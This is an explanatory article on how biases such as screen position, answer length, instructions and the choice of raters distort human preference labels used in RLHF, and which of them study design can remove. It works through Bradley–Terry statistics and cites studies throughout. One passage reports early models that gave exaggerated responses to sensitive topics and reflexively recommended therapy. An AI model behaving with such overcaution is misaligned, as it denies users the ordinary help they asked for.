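# Which biases in preference data can study design remove, and which must be modeled or accepted?

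## What does a preference label measure, and where does bias enter?

A preference label records which of two or more answers to the same prompt someone judged better. AI companies collect many such labels and use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, through a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first train a language model to continue passages of text, many of them from the internet. At that stage, it often responds to a question with rambling text that resembles a web page. Further training teaches it to answer, and preference labels provide much of the information about which answers people like.

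Developers rely on preference labels because nobody has written a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places RLHF among three kinds of training that follow the initial one. The other two are imitation of example answers and practice on tasks, such as mathematics, whose results a program can check. Preference labels are mainly useful when no such check exists, for qualities like tone, detail and caution. It is also hardest to tell whether a label is wrong in these cases.

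Labels can go wrong for reasons that have little to do with the answers. A rater, the person who gives the label, may favor whichever answer appears first on the screen. Better study design can deal with some of these distortions. Others come from the text, such as a preference for long answers, and a developer who cannot design them away has to model them statistically or accept them. Following a single label through the process helps distinguish the two kinds.

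### From a prompt to a trained model

Lambert's book gives two example answers to the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One is a single sentence of advice about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other has a heading, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits and a closing note about seeing a clinician. In practice, both answers in a comparison usually come from a recent version of the model being trained, because comparisons between its own outputs are more useful for training it than comparisons between another model's outputs.

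The rater reads both and marks a choice, often on a scale. A five-point scale might run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better"; some early projects used eight points, which rules out a tie. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that developers have commonly reduced even eight-point answers to a binary signal before training, which discards the strength of the preference. The label is also purely relative, so one answer on sleep can win even if both contain the same mistake.

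Next the developer fits a reward model to the labels. This is typically a language model with a small addition that makes it output one number, a score, for any prompt and answer. Training adjusts it until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. (Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on the pairs directly. They depend on the same labels.)

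Raters never see most of the answers that the reward model scores, so a pattern in a modest set of labels can affect a model's behavior everywhere. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early report from the AI company Anthropic, describes many models that gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that training had put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, which didn't surprise them given how they had collected the data. This could have happened even if every individual label was correct. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

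### The Bradley–Terry formula

The step from choices to scores usually rests on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each answer a positive strength *p* and sets the chance that A beats B at *p*_A / (*p*_A + *p*_B). If one writes each strength as an exponential, *p* = e^*r*, the formula becomes

P(A preferred) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

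Here *r* is the score, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores have a gap of 0, which gives a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Because the probabilities depend only on the gaps, adding ten points to every score changes none of them, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

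The developer fits the reward model by minimizing the average penalty across labels, where the penalty for each label is −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected). The penalty is about 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward the rater's order.

The standard formula contains only a score for each answer, with no term for the rater, the screen or the order of presentation. That single number therefore combines helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and whatever else swayed the choice. Anything that consistently tilts choices toward one kind of answer will end up in the scores, where it can't be distinguished from quality.

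### Random error and bias

Random error in preference data shrinks as labels accumulate. Suppose two answers are equally helpful, so careful raters would split evenly between them, but real raters get distracted and click the wrong button. With 100 labels, chance alone could easily give one answer 43 or 57 votes, but with 10,000, its share will rarely stray more than one percentage point from half.

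Now suppose that raters pick the longer of the two answers 60% of the time because length looks like effort. The Bradley–Terry fit turns that share into a score gap of about 0.4 in favor of the longer answer. This gap is bias, because collecting ten times as many labels would estimate it more precisely but would not remove it.

Actual labels mix the two. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labeling as measurement, in which an observed label equals a true value plus error. It divides the error into parts due to the item (some items are ambiguous for everyone), the rater (a steady tendency or a lack of expertise) and the occasion (tiredness, noise, hunger). The paper applies this model to 500 items, with four raters per item judging whether one sentence follows from another. Errors varied most between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the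 model's log-odds scale, compared with 0.30 between raters and 0.22 between rounds of labeling. Four raters are too few to say much about raters in general, and the task was not a preference judgment. Still, the result is evidence against the common practice of treating all disagreement as unstructured noise.

Averaging over a large pool of raters tends to cancel quirks that differ from rater to rater, but not quirks that the whole pool shares. Agreement between raters cannot reveal a shared quirk, since they agree on the quirk too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI judges, which are models that do the rater's job. On 141 safety items, differences among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in scores and the wording of the judges' prompt for less than 0.5%, so adding judges would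 steady the results far more than rewording the prompt. Whether the judges are correct is a separate question of validity, and answering it requires external ground truth.

### Bias relative to what?

In the length example, we assumed that the two answers were equally helpful. Without that assumption, the 60% shows only what raters chose. The long answer on sleep may be better for a reader who wants a plan and worse for somebody awake at three in the morning. We can call a label biased only if we specify its target, meaning what it should have measured.

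Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater can be consistent, in which case their disagreement comes from the wording of the question. In their account, averaging recovers a signal when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold reasonably stable views on it (some people answer without having any), and use an interface that does not distort their answers. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions, but are less sure that judgments about values do.

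The choice of word depends on whose judgment counts. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how a system should behave. Two influential papers from 2022 describe very different choices. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they screened raters partly by agreement with those researchers. Anthropic's team chose to "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit" and did not filter by agreement.

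Under the first model, a rater who departs from the designers' view has made an error, whereas under the authority model that rater has cast a vote that the designers have no right to remove. Coyne adds that instructions often don't specify which model applies. OpenAI, for example, told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. Coyne suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain why raters so often disagree.

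*Helpful or Safe?* reports a small test in which three independent scoring models rejudged 500 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used open preference dataset. Two general-purpose reward models reproduced the dataset's ordering 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a scorer built around safety did so only 45.2% of the time. That is about 24 pairs fewer than chance would give, which is weak evidence that the labels oppose safety. The labels seem to carry almost no information about safety, which makes them useless for measuring it even though they are decent labels for general quality.

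### Where bias can enter

Once the target is fixed, a label can miss it at any of these points:

- A developer picks the prompts, and a set heavy in one kind of request says little about how to handle the rest.
- The people who take on labeling work may judge differently from the people who will use the model.
- "Which answer is more helpful?" and "Which answer do you prefer?" are different questions and can draw different choices.
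- A screen can make one answer easier to read than the other, or push the end of a long one out of view.
- Whatever a rater reads first can color what comes second, both within a pair and from one pair to the next.
- If the screen shows who or what wrote an answer, a rater may end up judging the name.
- Raters bring habits and moods, such as favoring one side of the screen or hurrying at the end of a shift.
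- The text can win votes through its length, its formatting, its confident tone or its agreement with the rater, whether or not these serve the target.

A procedural bias is a distortion that a developer can change by running the study differently, without changing the answers. A content-tied bias comes from a property of the answer itself, so it appears in every study that uses that answer. Rater habits can cause either kind. A habit of clicking the answer on the left is procedural, but a habit of rewarding length is content-tied because it depends on the text. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar list of influences on human judgment, including instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design. One of its remedies for long answers that merely look more helpful is length-controlled evaluation, which makes the correction after the rater has finished.

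### What survey research had already worked out

Researchers in two older fields encountered most of these problems first. Survey methodology is the study of how to get accurate answers from people who represent a population, and psychometrics is the study of how to measure things like ability and attitude that nobody can observe directly. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argued that AI developers should borrow from survey methodology, because a labeling task is in many respects a web survey and also needs accurate answers from the right people.

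On accuracy, they start from a standard account of how someone answers a survey question, in which the person understands the question, searches memory, forms a judgment, and fits it to the available options. Errors can enter at each step. Someone comparing the two answers on sleep may take "helpful" to mean thorough, skim the longer answer, or find no button for "both are fine". Survey researchers also know that respondents take shortcuts when a task is tiring, and that answers to opinion questions are especially sensitive to context because people often form the opinion on the spot.

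Eckman and her coauthors proposed that developers randomize the order in which raters see items, which spreads order effects across items but doesn't remove them. They also proposed testing instructions on a small group before launch, recording details of the labeling process such as time per screen, telling raters who rush to slow down, and including items with known answers.

The choice of people can introduce selection bias. A survey on health insurance that recruits in doctors' waiting rooms will overstate coverage, because insured people are more likely to be there. Labels have the same problem whenever the traits that lead people into labeling work also affect how they judge. Among the workers who labeled data for InstructGPT, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. A developer can recruit more widely, give extra weight to underrepresented groups, or train raters to judge more alike.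 Survey researchers wouldn't train respondents this way, because they want to record differences between people. Whether a developer should do so depends on what the labels are meant to measure.

The paper presents many of these points as hypotheses. Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on some of them, such as whether plainer wording in instructions improves labels. A 2026 course for survey researchers by Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, fills in part of the structure by mapping labeling onto total survey error, a framework that treats every stage of a survey as a possible source of error. The course covers which items get labeled, as well as whether the labels are correct and who gave them.

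D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onward. They describe RLHF as a hybrid of survey research, because it elicits, filters and combines human judgments, and content moderation, because it determines what a system may say. They find that, as surveys, current pipelines fall short on construct validity (whether the question captures the concept), on defining the population, and on how they combine and interpret the answers. They also argue that developers tell raters in advance what good behavior is. If so, a better-run survey would mostly measure the developer's own rules more precisely. This is a problem if the developer presents the result as human preference, but not if it openly wants raters to stand in for its staff.

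Outsiders can seldom tell which of these they are looking at. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected the data, and that the effect of small interface changes is still poorly studied.

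## Which biases can random assignment remove in principle?

On average, random assignment can remove the influence of a suspected cause of bias if the researcher can set that cause independently of the text and the target does not include it. For example, a developer can toss a coin to decide which of the two answers about sleep appears on the left. The length of the detailed answer cannot be randomized this way, because changing it means writing a different answer.

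The condition about the target is easy to overlook. A developer could ask half the raters, chosen at random, "Which answer is more accurate?" and the other half "Which answer do you prefer?" The developer controls the wording completely, but pooling the votes would produce labels for a blend of two targets, which is probably not what anyone wanted. Randomizing screen position avoids this problem, because hardly anyone would count an answer's position as part of its helpfulness.

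A rater who favors the answer on the left will still favor it when the order is random. But each answer then appears on the left about equally often, so the bias is no longer correlated with any property of the answers.

### Adding order and length to the formula

Statisticians who rank sports teams have long added a term for playing at home to the Bradley–Terry formula, and a term for appearing first works the same way. With another term for length, the formula becomes

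logit P(A preferred) = quality gap + δ·*s* + λ·(length gap).

The logit of a probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). It inverts the logistic function σ, turning a share of votes back into a score gap. *s* is +1 when A comes first and −1 when B comes first, and δ is the advantage of coming first. The length gap is A's length minus B's, in hundreds of words, and λ is the effect of length beyond anything the extra words add to quality.

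According to *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Davidson and Beaver introduced the order effect in 1977 by multiplying the first item's strength by a constant. The logarithm of that constant is the added δ. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, allows any number of such terms, provided that each term favoring A counts equally against B.

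Now suppose the better answer in every pair is also 100 words longer. The true quality gap is 0.5, the extra length adds 0.4, and appearing first adds 0.3.

| Position of the better answer | Score gap | Share of votes it wins |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 77% |
| Second | 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 65% |

With random order, the developer sees both shares. Half the difference between the two score gaps is 0.3, which recovers δ, and their average is 0.9. (Pooling the votes and ignoring order gives about 0.88, a slight shrinkage.)

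The 0.9 is the sum of the quality gap and the length effect, and the votes alone can't separate the two. A quality gap of 0.9 with no length effect predicts exactly the same vote shares. So does a quality gap of −0.1 with a length effect of 1.0, which would make the longer answer the worse one. The estimate will settle at 0.9, not 0.5, however many labels the developer collects.

Yan's conditions for a unique solution show that a more varied set of pairs, in which the better answer is not always longer, is not enough by itself to separate length bias from quality. If every answer has its own free score, and the added term is the difference between fixed attributes of the two answers, the votes cannot determine the term's coefficient, λ. For length, raising λ by 0.1 and lowering every answer's score by 0.1 per 100 words would leave every predicted vote unchanged. A regression on length can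 therefore estimate λ only if the analyst restricts the scores, for example by assuming that quality does not vary with length once other measured features are held fixed.

The order term avoids the problem because the same answer can come first in one comparison and second in another. Leaving the term out can still distort the scores. Yan simulated contests in which each pair met once and the lower-numbered item always had the advantage. In the standard model, the largest error in any item's score grew quickly with the size of the advantage and did not shrink as the number of items increased. With the order term added, the error changed only slightly as the advantage grew.

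### What can happen to a cause

The simplest remedy is to hide the cause of a bias from raters. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people rate chatbot answers with a slider. They recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but never showed it to raters, to keep one score from anchoring the next. If raters do not see a cause and cannot infer it, researchers do not need to randomize or model it.

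Some causes of bias cannot be withheld from raters. Raters have to read one of the answers first, so the best a developer can do is randomize the order. This turns the bias into noise, whose effect shrinks as labels accumulate.

A developer cannot set how severe a rater is, but assigning raters to answers at random would still turn differences in severity into noise. A developer can do better by having several people score the same answers, estimating how much lower one of them tends to score, and correcting for the difference. Without overlapping judgments, the developer can't distinguish a severe rater from one who happened to get bad answers.

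Randomizing the order of presentation or the choice of rater cannot remove biases caused by features of the text itself, such as the 0.4 for length, because those features stay the same in any order and for any rater.

### When every rater gets the same treatment

Randomization also can't remove the effect of something a developer could vary but never does. If all raters read the same instruction, its effect is present in every label, and its size can't be estimated from the data. Part of the effect may cancel, because an instruction that makes raters equally harsher toward both answers doesn't change the gap between them. But if the instruction makes raters look for detail, it will help the more detailed answer in every pair, and that advantage will appear in the fitted scores as higher quality.

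Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured such effects in a related task, deciding whether tweets contain offensive language or hate speech. They reanalyzed 44,900 human ratings of the same 3,000 tweets, collected under five versions of the task. The share of tweets marked as offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across versions, and the share marked as hate speech 2.7 points. They estimated the sampling error for 3,000 tweets at less than one point.

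They then gave the tweets to seven language models under 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether they asked the two questions together, showed tweets singly or in batches of six, and asked for a confidence score. Rerunning the same model on the same version gave a median agreement of 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between versions, agreement fell to 0.76. A developer who checks an AI judge only by running it again would therefore miss the larger source of variation. Testing the wording on people would not have shown how it affects the models, because asking both questions together lowered the human share of "offensive" labels by 6 points but raised the models' share by almost 3.

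These were judgments of single tweets, so the effect sizes may not carry over to preference labels, but the logic does, and so does the remedy of varying the treatment. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) found that the design of a labeling task affects the models trained on the labels, and suggested varying the task structure when collecting human labels. A developer who writes several reasonable versions of a task and assigns them at random can measure the differences between them, though only for the versions somebody thought to write. Where the wording defines the target, the developer has to choose a version rather than average over them.

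### Who judges which prompt

So far the examples have assumed that any rater might judge any prompt. In much preference data this is false, because people type their own prompts and then judge the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyze the consequences with a framework from causal inference, the branch of statistics that asks what would have happened under different conditions. They treat a prompt and its two answers as a treatment, like a drug in a trial, and the label as the outcome. Each person has a potential label for every possible treatment, but gives labels for only a few. A reward model has to predict the rest. Three assumptions are enough to justify reading the recorded votes as evidence about them:

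- **Consistency.** The recorded label is the one this person would give to this prompt and these answers. The assumption would fail if, say, the screen cut off half of one answer, because the rater then judged a different text from the one on file.
- **Unconfoundedness.** Which treatments a person judges is unrelated to how that person would judge them.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of reaching a rater.

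Text data cannot satisfy positivity in the literal sense, because raters will only ever see a tiny part of what people and models could write. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore use a weaker version. They assume that raters respond only to certain underlying features, such as topic, correctness, tone and length, so two texts with the same features get the same reaction. The data then only need to contain every combination of features. They call this latent positivity because nobody observes the features directly. It makes it possible to learn from a limited set of texts, but only under the strong assumption that the features include everything that matters to raters.

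Prompts that raters write themselves threaten unconfoundedness, because a rater's traits can affect both which answers they see and which they prefer. In the paper's example, medical experts are more likely to ask about niche topics, which leads to answers full of jargon, and are also more inclined to prefer such answers.

To illustrate how large this bias could be, suppose that half of all users are experts, who choose the jargon-heavy answer to a technical question 80% of the time, and half are novices, who choose it 30% of the time. If both groups judged answers to the same technical prompts, the jargon-heavy answer would win 55% of the votes. If instead each user judged answers to their own prompts, and experts wrote 90% of the technical ones, it would win 75%. A reward model fitted to labels from the second case would overrate jargon for novices who ask technical questions.

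Assigning prompts at random restores the 55%, but it does not make experts and novices agree, and a model trained toward the average may suit neither group. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly argue, in causal terms, that after randomization a person's background no longer confounds the comparison, but the same answer still affects people differently.

The 75% may also not be a mistake. A company that wants to satisfy the people who ask technical questions already has the right raters, and random assignment would replace some of them with novices who may not understand the answers. The 75% becomes a bias when the company uses these raters' labels to predict what everyone would want.

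### Evidence on assigned and self-written prompts

For the PRISM dataset, people in 75 countries wrote their own prompts to 21 language models, so the data show how closely people's prompts are related to their traits. Kirk and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, gender and religion predicted a person's choice of topic, after accounting for whether the person had chosen an open, values-related or controversial conversation. About 11% of the associations were statistically significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. For example, older people talked more about elections and travel, and people in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Traits predicted topics only loosely, though, since each topic still drew a wide mix of people.

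Topic also affected which models did well. For example, zephyr-7b ranked high in controversial conversations and poorly in open ones. A ranking of models from such data therefore partly reflects who took part and what they wanted to discuss. However, Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even within clusters of practically identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked.

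Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated random assignment using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which raters judged one set of prompts only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets in which the type of prompt matched the rater's objective always, half the time (as under random assignment), or somewhere in between. They then tested how well reward models predicted choices in mismatched cases, such as when a rater judged an ordinary request for help on harmlessness.

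With perfect matching, all three model designs got about 54% of these cases right, barely better than guessing. With random matching, they got between 60% and 64% right, but their accuracy on matched cases fell by two or three points.

One model included a penalty to discourage it from using the type of prompt as a shortcut. When 10% of the training data was mismatched, this model got 59% of the mismatched test cases right, against 56% for the simplest model. When none was mismatched, it did slightly worse than the simplest model. Better modeling helped when there was a little overlap between raters and prompts, but it could not substitute for that overlap. The experiment was easier than practice in one respect, because the models received each rater's objective as an input, while a chat company usually has to guess it.

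A developer can also collect judgments on both preset prompts and prompts that participants choose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which 3,603 people in five countries judged answers to preset prompts and then to prompts of their own. The preset prompts let researchers compare people on the same questions, while the participants' own prompts cover what they care about. Because the preset prompts came first, a difference between the two parts could also come from practice or tiredness. Randomizing which part comes first would remove this bias.

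### Features that vary together

Even perfectly random assignment of prompts does not separate features that tend to occur together in the answers. In another of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, complete answers are rarely short, so few pairs show whether raters would give up completeness or brevity.

They measured how correlation between features affects reward models using UltraFeedback, where each answer has separate scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated the labels with a formula that gave three quarters of the weight to following instructions and one quarter to truthfulness, which rules out confounding by raters. Then they trained reward models on sets of answer pairs, varying the correlation between the pairs' differences on the two scores from 0 to 0.9. On new pairs in which the features favored different answers, accuracy fell from 64.5% at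 zero correlation to 57.8% at 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so a developer who tests only on similar data would not notice the problem. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, well inside the range where the problem appeared.

Only pairs in which the two features favor different answers carry information about the features' relative weight. If one answer is both more truthful and better at following instructions, it wins whatever the weights are. If the gaps between the answers on the two features follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of informative pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. This share is 50% at zero correlation, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. At a correlation of 1 there are no informative pairs, and the developer can estimate only the sum of the two weights, no matter how many votes are collected.

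Political scientists face the same difficulty when they study persuasion. Egami and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, point out that analysts usually want to know the effect of some feature of a text but can randomize only whole texts. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, prove that randomizing texts is not enough to isolate that effect, because random assignment controls who reads a text but not what else the text contains. Researchers must also assume that the unmeasured features either have no effect or are unrelated to the one of interest, much as they would in a study without randomization. Fong and Grimmer also reviewed 51 articles from two leading journals. Of the 29 survey experiments in that review, about two thirds used texts in which some other feature could have produced the result, and nearly all used only one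 text per condition.

Researchers can set the feature themselves by editing the text. Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, tried this with intellectual humility in political arguments. Comparing existing arguments would have been misleading because they also differed in other ways. For example, one arrogant argument for gun control called guns "weapons of murder", while a humble one used no such colorful language. So the researchers had one group of participants write arguments and another group edit them, changing only the humility. From 6,994 evaluations of 1,830 texts, they concluded that humble wording may make an argument seem less aggressive but also less informative and less persuasive. The method depends on editors changing nothing else, which anyone can check by comparing the two versions.

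Automated editing is cheaper but harder to trust. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) had language models write texts while adjusting the models' internal activity to strengthen one feature. They warn that such changes are rarely "surgical" and tend to shift related features too. Researchers can try to correct for this by controlling statistically for a language model's numerical summary of the rest of the text, but a good summary also contains the edited feature. Edited and unedited texts then never look alike on the summary, so positivity fails. A cruder summary avoids this but misses some of the side effects. Tierney and colleagues had this problem in simulations based on their own data, where methods built on language models estimated the effect of humility less accurately than simple word counts did. Feldman and colleagues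 propose removing from the summary whatever the edited feature predicts, then controlling for what is left. This reduced the error in partly simulated data, but it still requires the remaining summary to capture everything else that influenced readers.

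## Does swapping the order of answers remove position bias?

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears, for example on the left of the screen. Swapping the order stops the bias from favoring one answer over the other, as long as the bias is equally strong whatever the answers say. But the bias still affects individual votes, which makes clear preferences look weaker than they are. To correct for this, the model needs a position term, so the study has to record where each answer appeared.

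### Ways to vary the order

For two answers, the simplest design is to toss a coin before every comparison to decide which answer comes first. This needs no extra labels, but it balances the order only on average. If a pair gets four labels, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four raters see the same order. Collecting a judgment in each order balances every pair exactly and shows how often the order changes the verdict, but it uses a second label that the developer could have used for a new pair. A compromise is to toss a coin for most pairs and repeat a small sample with the answers flipped.

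Four answers can appear in 24 orders, which is usually too many to collect. A Latin square needs only as many orders as there are answers, and puts each answer in each position once. The easiest way to make one is by rotation: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. However, B comes directly after A in three of these four orders and never directly after C or D. If A is very good, B will repeatedly look worse by comparison. A balanced Latin square, such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB, avoids this because each answer directly follows every other answer once. With five answers, the same balance requires ten orders.

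*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) used rotations to study AI judges that grade a single answer by picking from a list of five scores, each with a description. The study listed the scores in ten orders, five rotations forward and five backward, so that each score appeared in each position twice. But the score 3 was only ever next to 2 or 4. A different set of ten orders could have balanced the neighbors as well.

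### Carryover from one item to the next

Neighboring items matter because of carryover, the effect of one item on the judgment of the next. A rater who has just read two sloppy answers may be generous to the next two. If the rater is equally generous to both, the carryover cancels out in the comparison. This is an advantage of comparing answers over scoring them one at a time. The carryover does not cancel if the last pair changed what the rater looks for. For example, a rater who has just caught an invented fact may check the next pair more closely and reward the more careful answer.

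The usual remedy is to shuffle the items separately for each rater. If all raters saw the same shuffled list, each pair would always follow the same one, and adding raters would not average out the preceding pair's influence. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, randomized the order across participants, who each answered about 18 questions.

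A rater who sees the same pair in both orders may recognize it and repeat the earlier verdict. This carryover makes the choice look more stable than it is. To reduce it, the developer can leave a long gap between the two showings or give them to different raters. With different raters, though, a changed verdict may come from a difference between people rather than from the order.

### What swapping does to the gap

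Without the length term, the formula from the previous section gives answer A log-odds of *d* + δ when it comes first and *d* − δ when it comes second, where *d* is the true gap in A's favor and δ is the advantage of coming first. If both equal 1, A wins σ(2), or 88%, of the votes when it comes first and σ(0), or 50%, when second. With equally many votes in each order, A wins 69% overall.

Without position bias, A would have won σ(1), or 73%, of the votes. A developer who pools the votes and ignores order will convert the observed 69% into a gap of log(0.69 / 0.31), or about 0.80, instead of 1. The estimate is too small because σ is S-shaped. Starting from a gap of 1, position bias adds 15 percentage points to A's share in one order and subtracts 23 in the other, so the two effects don't cancel.

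For any gap and push, the pooled votes give

recovered gap = log[(e^*d* + *c*) / (e^(−*d*) + *c*)], where *c* = (e^δ + e^(−δ)) / 2.

If *d* is positive, the top of the fraction is larger than the bottom, so the better answer keeps its majority however strong the push is. The size of the gap has no such protection, as these values for a true gap of 1 show:

| Push | Wins when first | Wins when second | Pooled | Recovered gap |
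|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 79% | 67% | 73% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 0.20 |

The same shrinkage occurs whether the developer tosses a coin or collects both orders. More labels do not reduce it.

Adding the position term restores the full gap, because the model then averages log-odds (here, 2 and 0 average to 1) instead of vote shares.

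Another correction is to collect both orders and discard every pair on which the verdict changes, but this errs in the other direction by overstating the gap between the answers. If the two judgments are independent, A wins both with probability 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.44 and loses both with probability 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.06. A therefore wins 88% of the consistent verdicts, which corresponds to a gap of 2, twice the true value. For any gap and any push from position, this method cancels the push but doubles the gap. Analysts can correct for this by halving the result; otherwise, they will report preferences as much stronger than they are.

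### When the correction fails

A model with a single position term assumes that position affects every rater equally. Suppose that half the raters favor the first answer by 1 and the other half favor the second by 1. If answer A is better by a true gap of 1, it wins 69% of the votes in either order. The model then estimates a position effect of zero, but the recovered gap is still 0.80 rather than 1. Position can therefore affect individual votes even when the overall win rate is balanced, as on Compar:IA, a French site where the public compares chatbots and first answers win 49.94% of the votes. To detect opposite biases, the developer needs repeated judgments from the same raters to estimate each rater's bias separately.

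The size of the push can also depend on the text. An answer with a strong opening paragraph may gain more from coming first than its rival would. Suppose the true gap in log-odds is 1 in A's favor, and that A gains 1 from coming first while B gains only 0.4. The log-odds for A are then 2 in one order and 0.6 in the other, and their average is 1.3. A true gap of 1.3 with a constant push of 0.7 would produce the same votes. As with length, no number of labels can separate the two explanations. It's also unclear which order gives the right result, since a chatbot's user normally sees only one answer.

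*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a case in which position bias depended on the text being judged. The data come from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. Each model saw every pair in both orders. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions it had written itself, its choice depended on the order in 72% of pairs, compared with 26% for descriptions written by other models.

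Because of this difference, swapping shrank some preferences much more than others. Over all trials, Llama chose its own descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time, about 20 points below its rate for other models' descriptions. Among pairs with the same verdict in both orders, it chose its own 83% of the time, about two points above its rate for the other models'. Swapping preserved the direction of each preference, for model text over human text, but it produced a false difference between the models' texts that made Llama appear biased against its own writing. Żatuchin recommends that future studies record the position in every trial and model the shrinkage rather than drop the affected pairs.

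### How large is the effect in people?

In human preference data, position bias seems to be small and, where it appears, to favor the second answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters compared two answers to each prompt on a six-step scale that did not allow a tie. Their average rating favored the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points, and showed no preference in the rest. Verdicts of "slightly better" account for 3.7 of the 5.1 points. A constant bias toward the second answer would produce this pattern, because it would change the most votes when the answers are close.

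Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, which could also explain the lean toward them. Raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness before choosing, and the second answer had the higher score in 39.3% of pairs, against 33.9% for the first. These scores don't show which explanation is right, because better answers and a habit of favoring the later one would both raise the second answer's score. Using a coin toss to order the answers in each pair would have ruled out the stronger-model explanation with almost no effort.

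The team also trained one type of model on every pair twice, the second time with the two answers and the label swapped. This discourages the model from learning its own position bias. It cannot undo the effect of position on the original label, because the human rater saw only one order.

A newer dataset, *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a similar imbalance. It tests the social skills of 15 language models, and at least three people compared each pair of role-played replies. Option B received 43.63% of the 17,676 votes and option A 39.23%, and the rest were ties. This is very unlikely to be chance, because the difference would be more than three standard errors even if every three votes contained no more information than one. The difference measures position bias only if the replies shown as A and B were equally good on average.

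If position explains the whole lean in both datasets, the second answer wins about 53% of the decided comparisons. For equally good answers, this corresponds to a push of 0.11 to 0.13. If many answers were far apart in quality, the push would have to be larger, because it would change fewer verdicts. With typical gaps of 2, a push of about 0.3 would produce the same 53%, but a true gap of 1 would still appear as 0.98. This shrinkage hardly matters for human raters unless some favor the first answer and others the second, so that their biases partly cancel in the average. Position bias would matter more if a developer always put the new model's answer second, because the new model would then win about 53% of decided comparisons against an equally good model.

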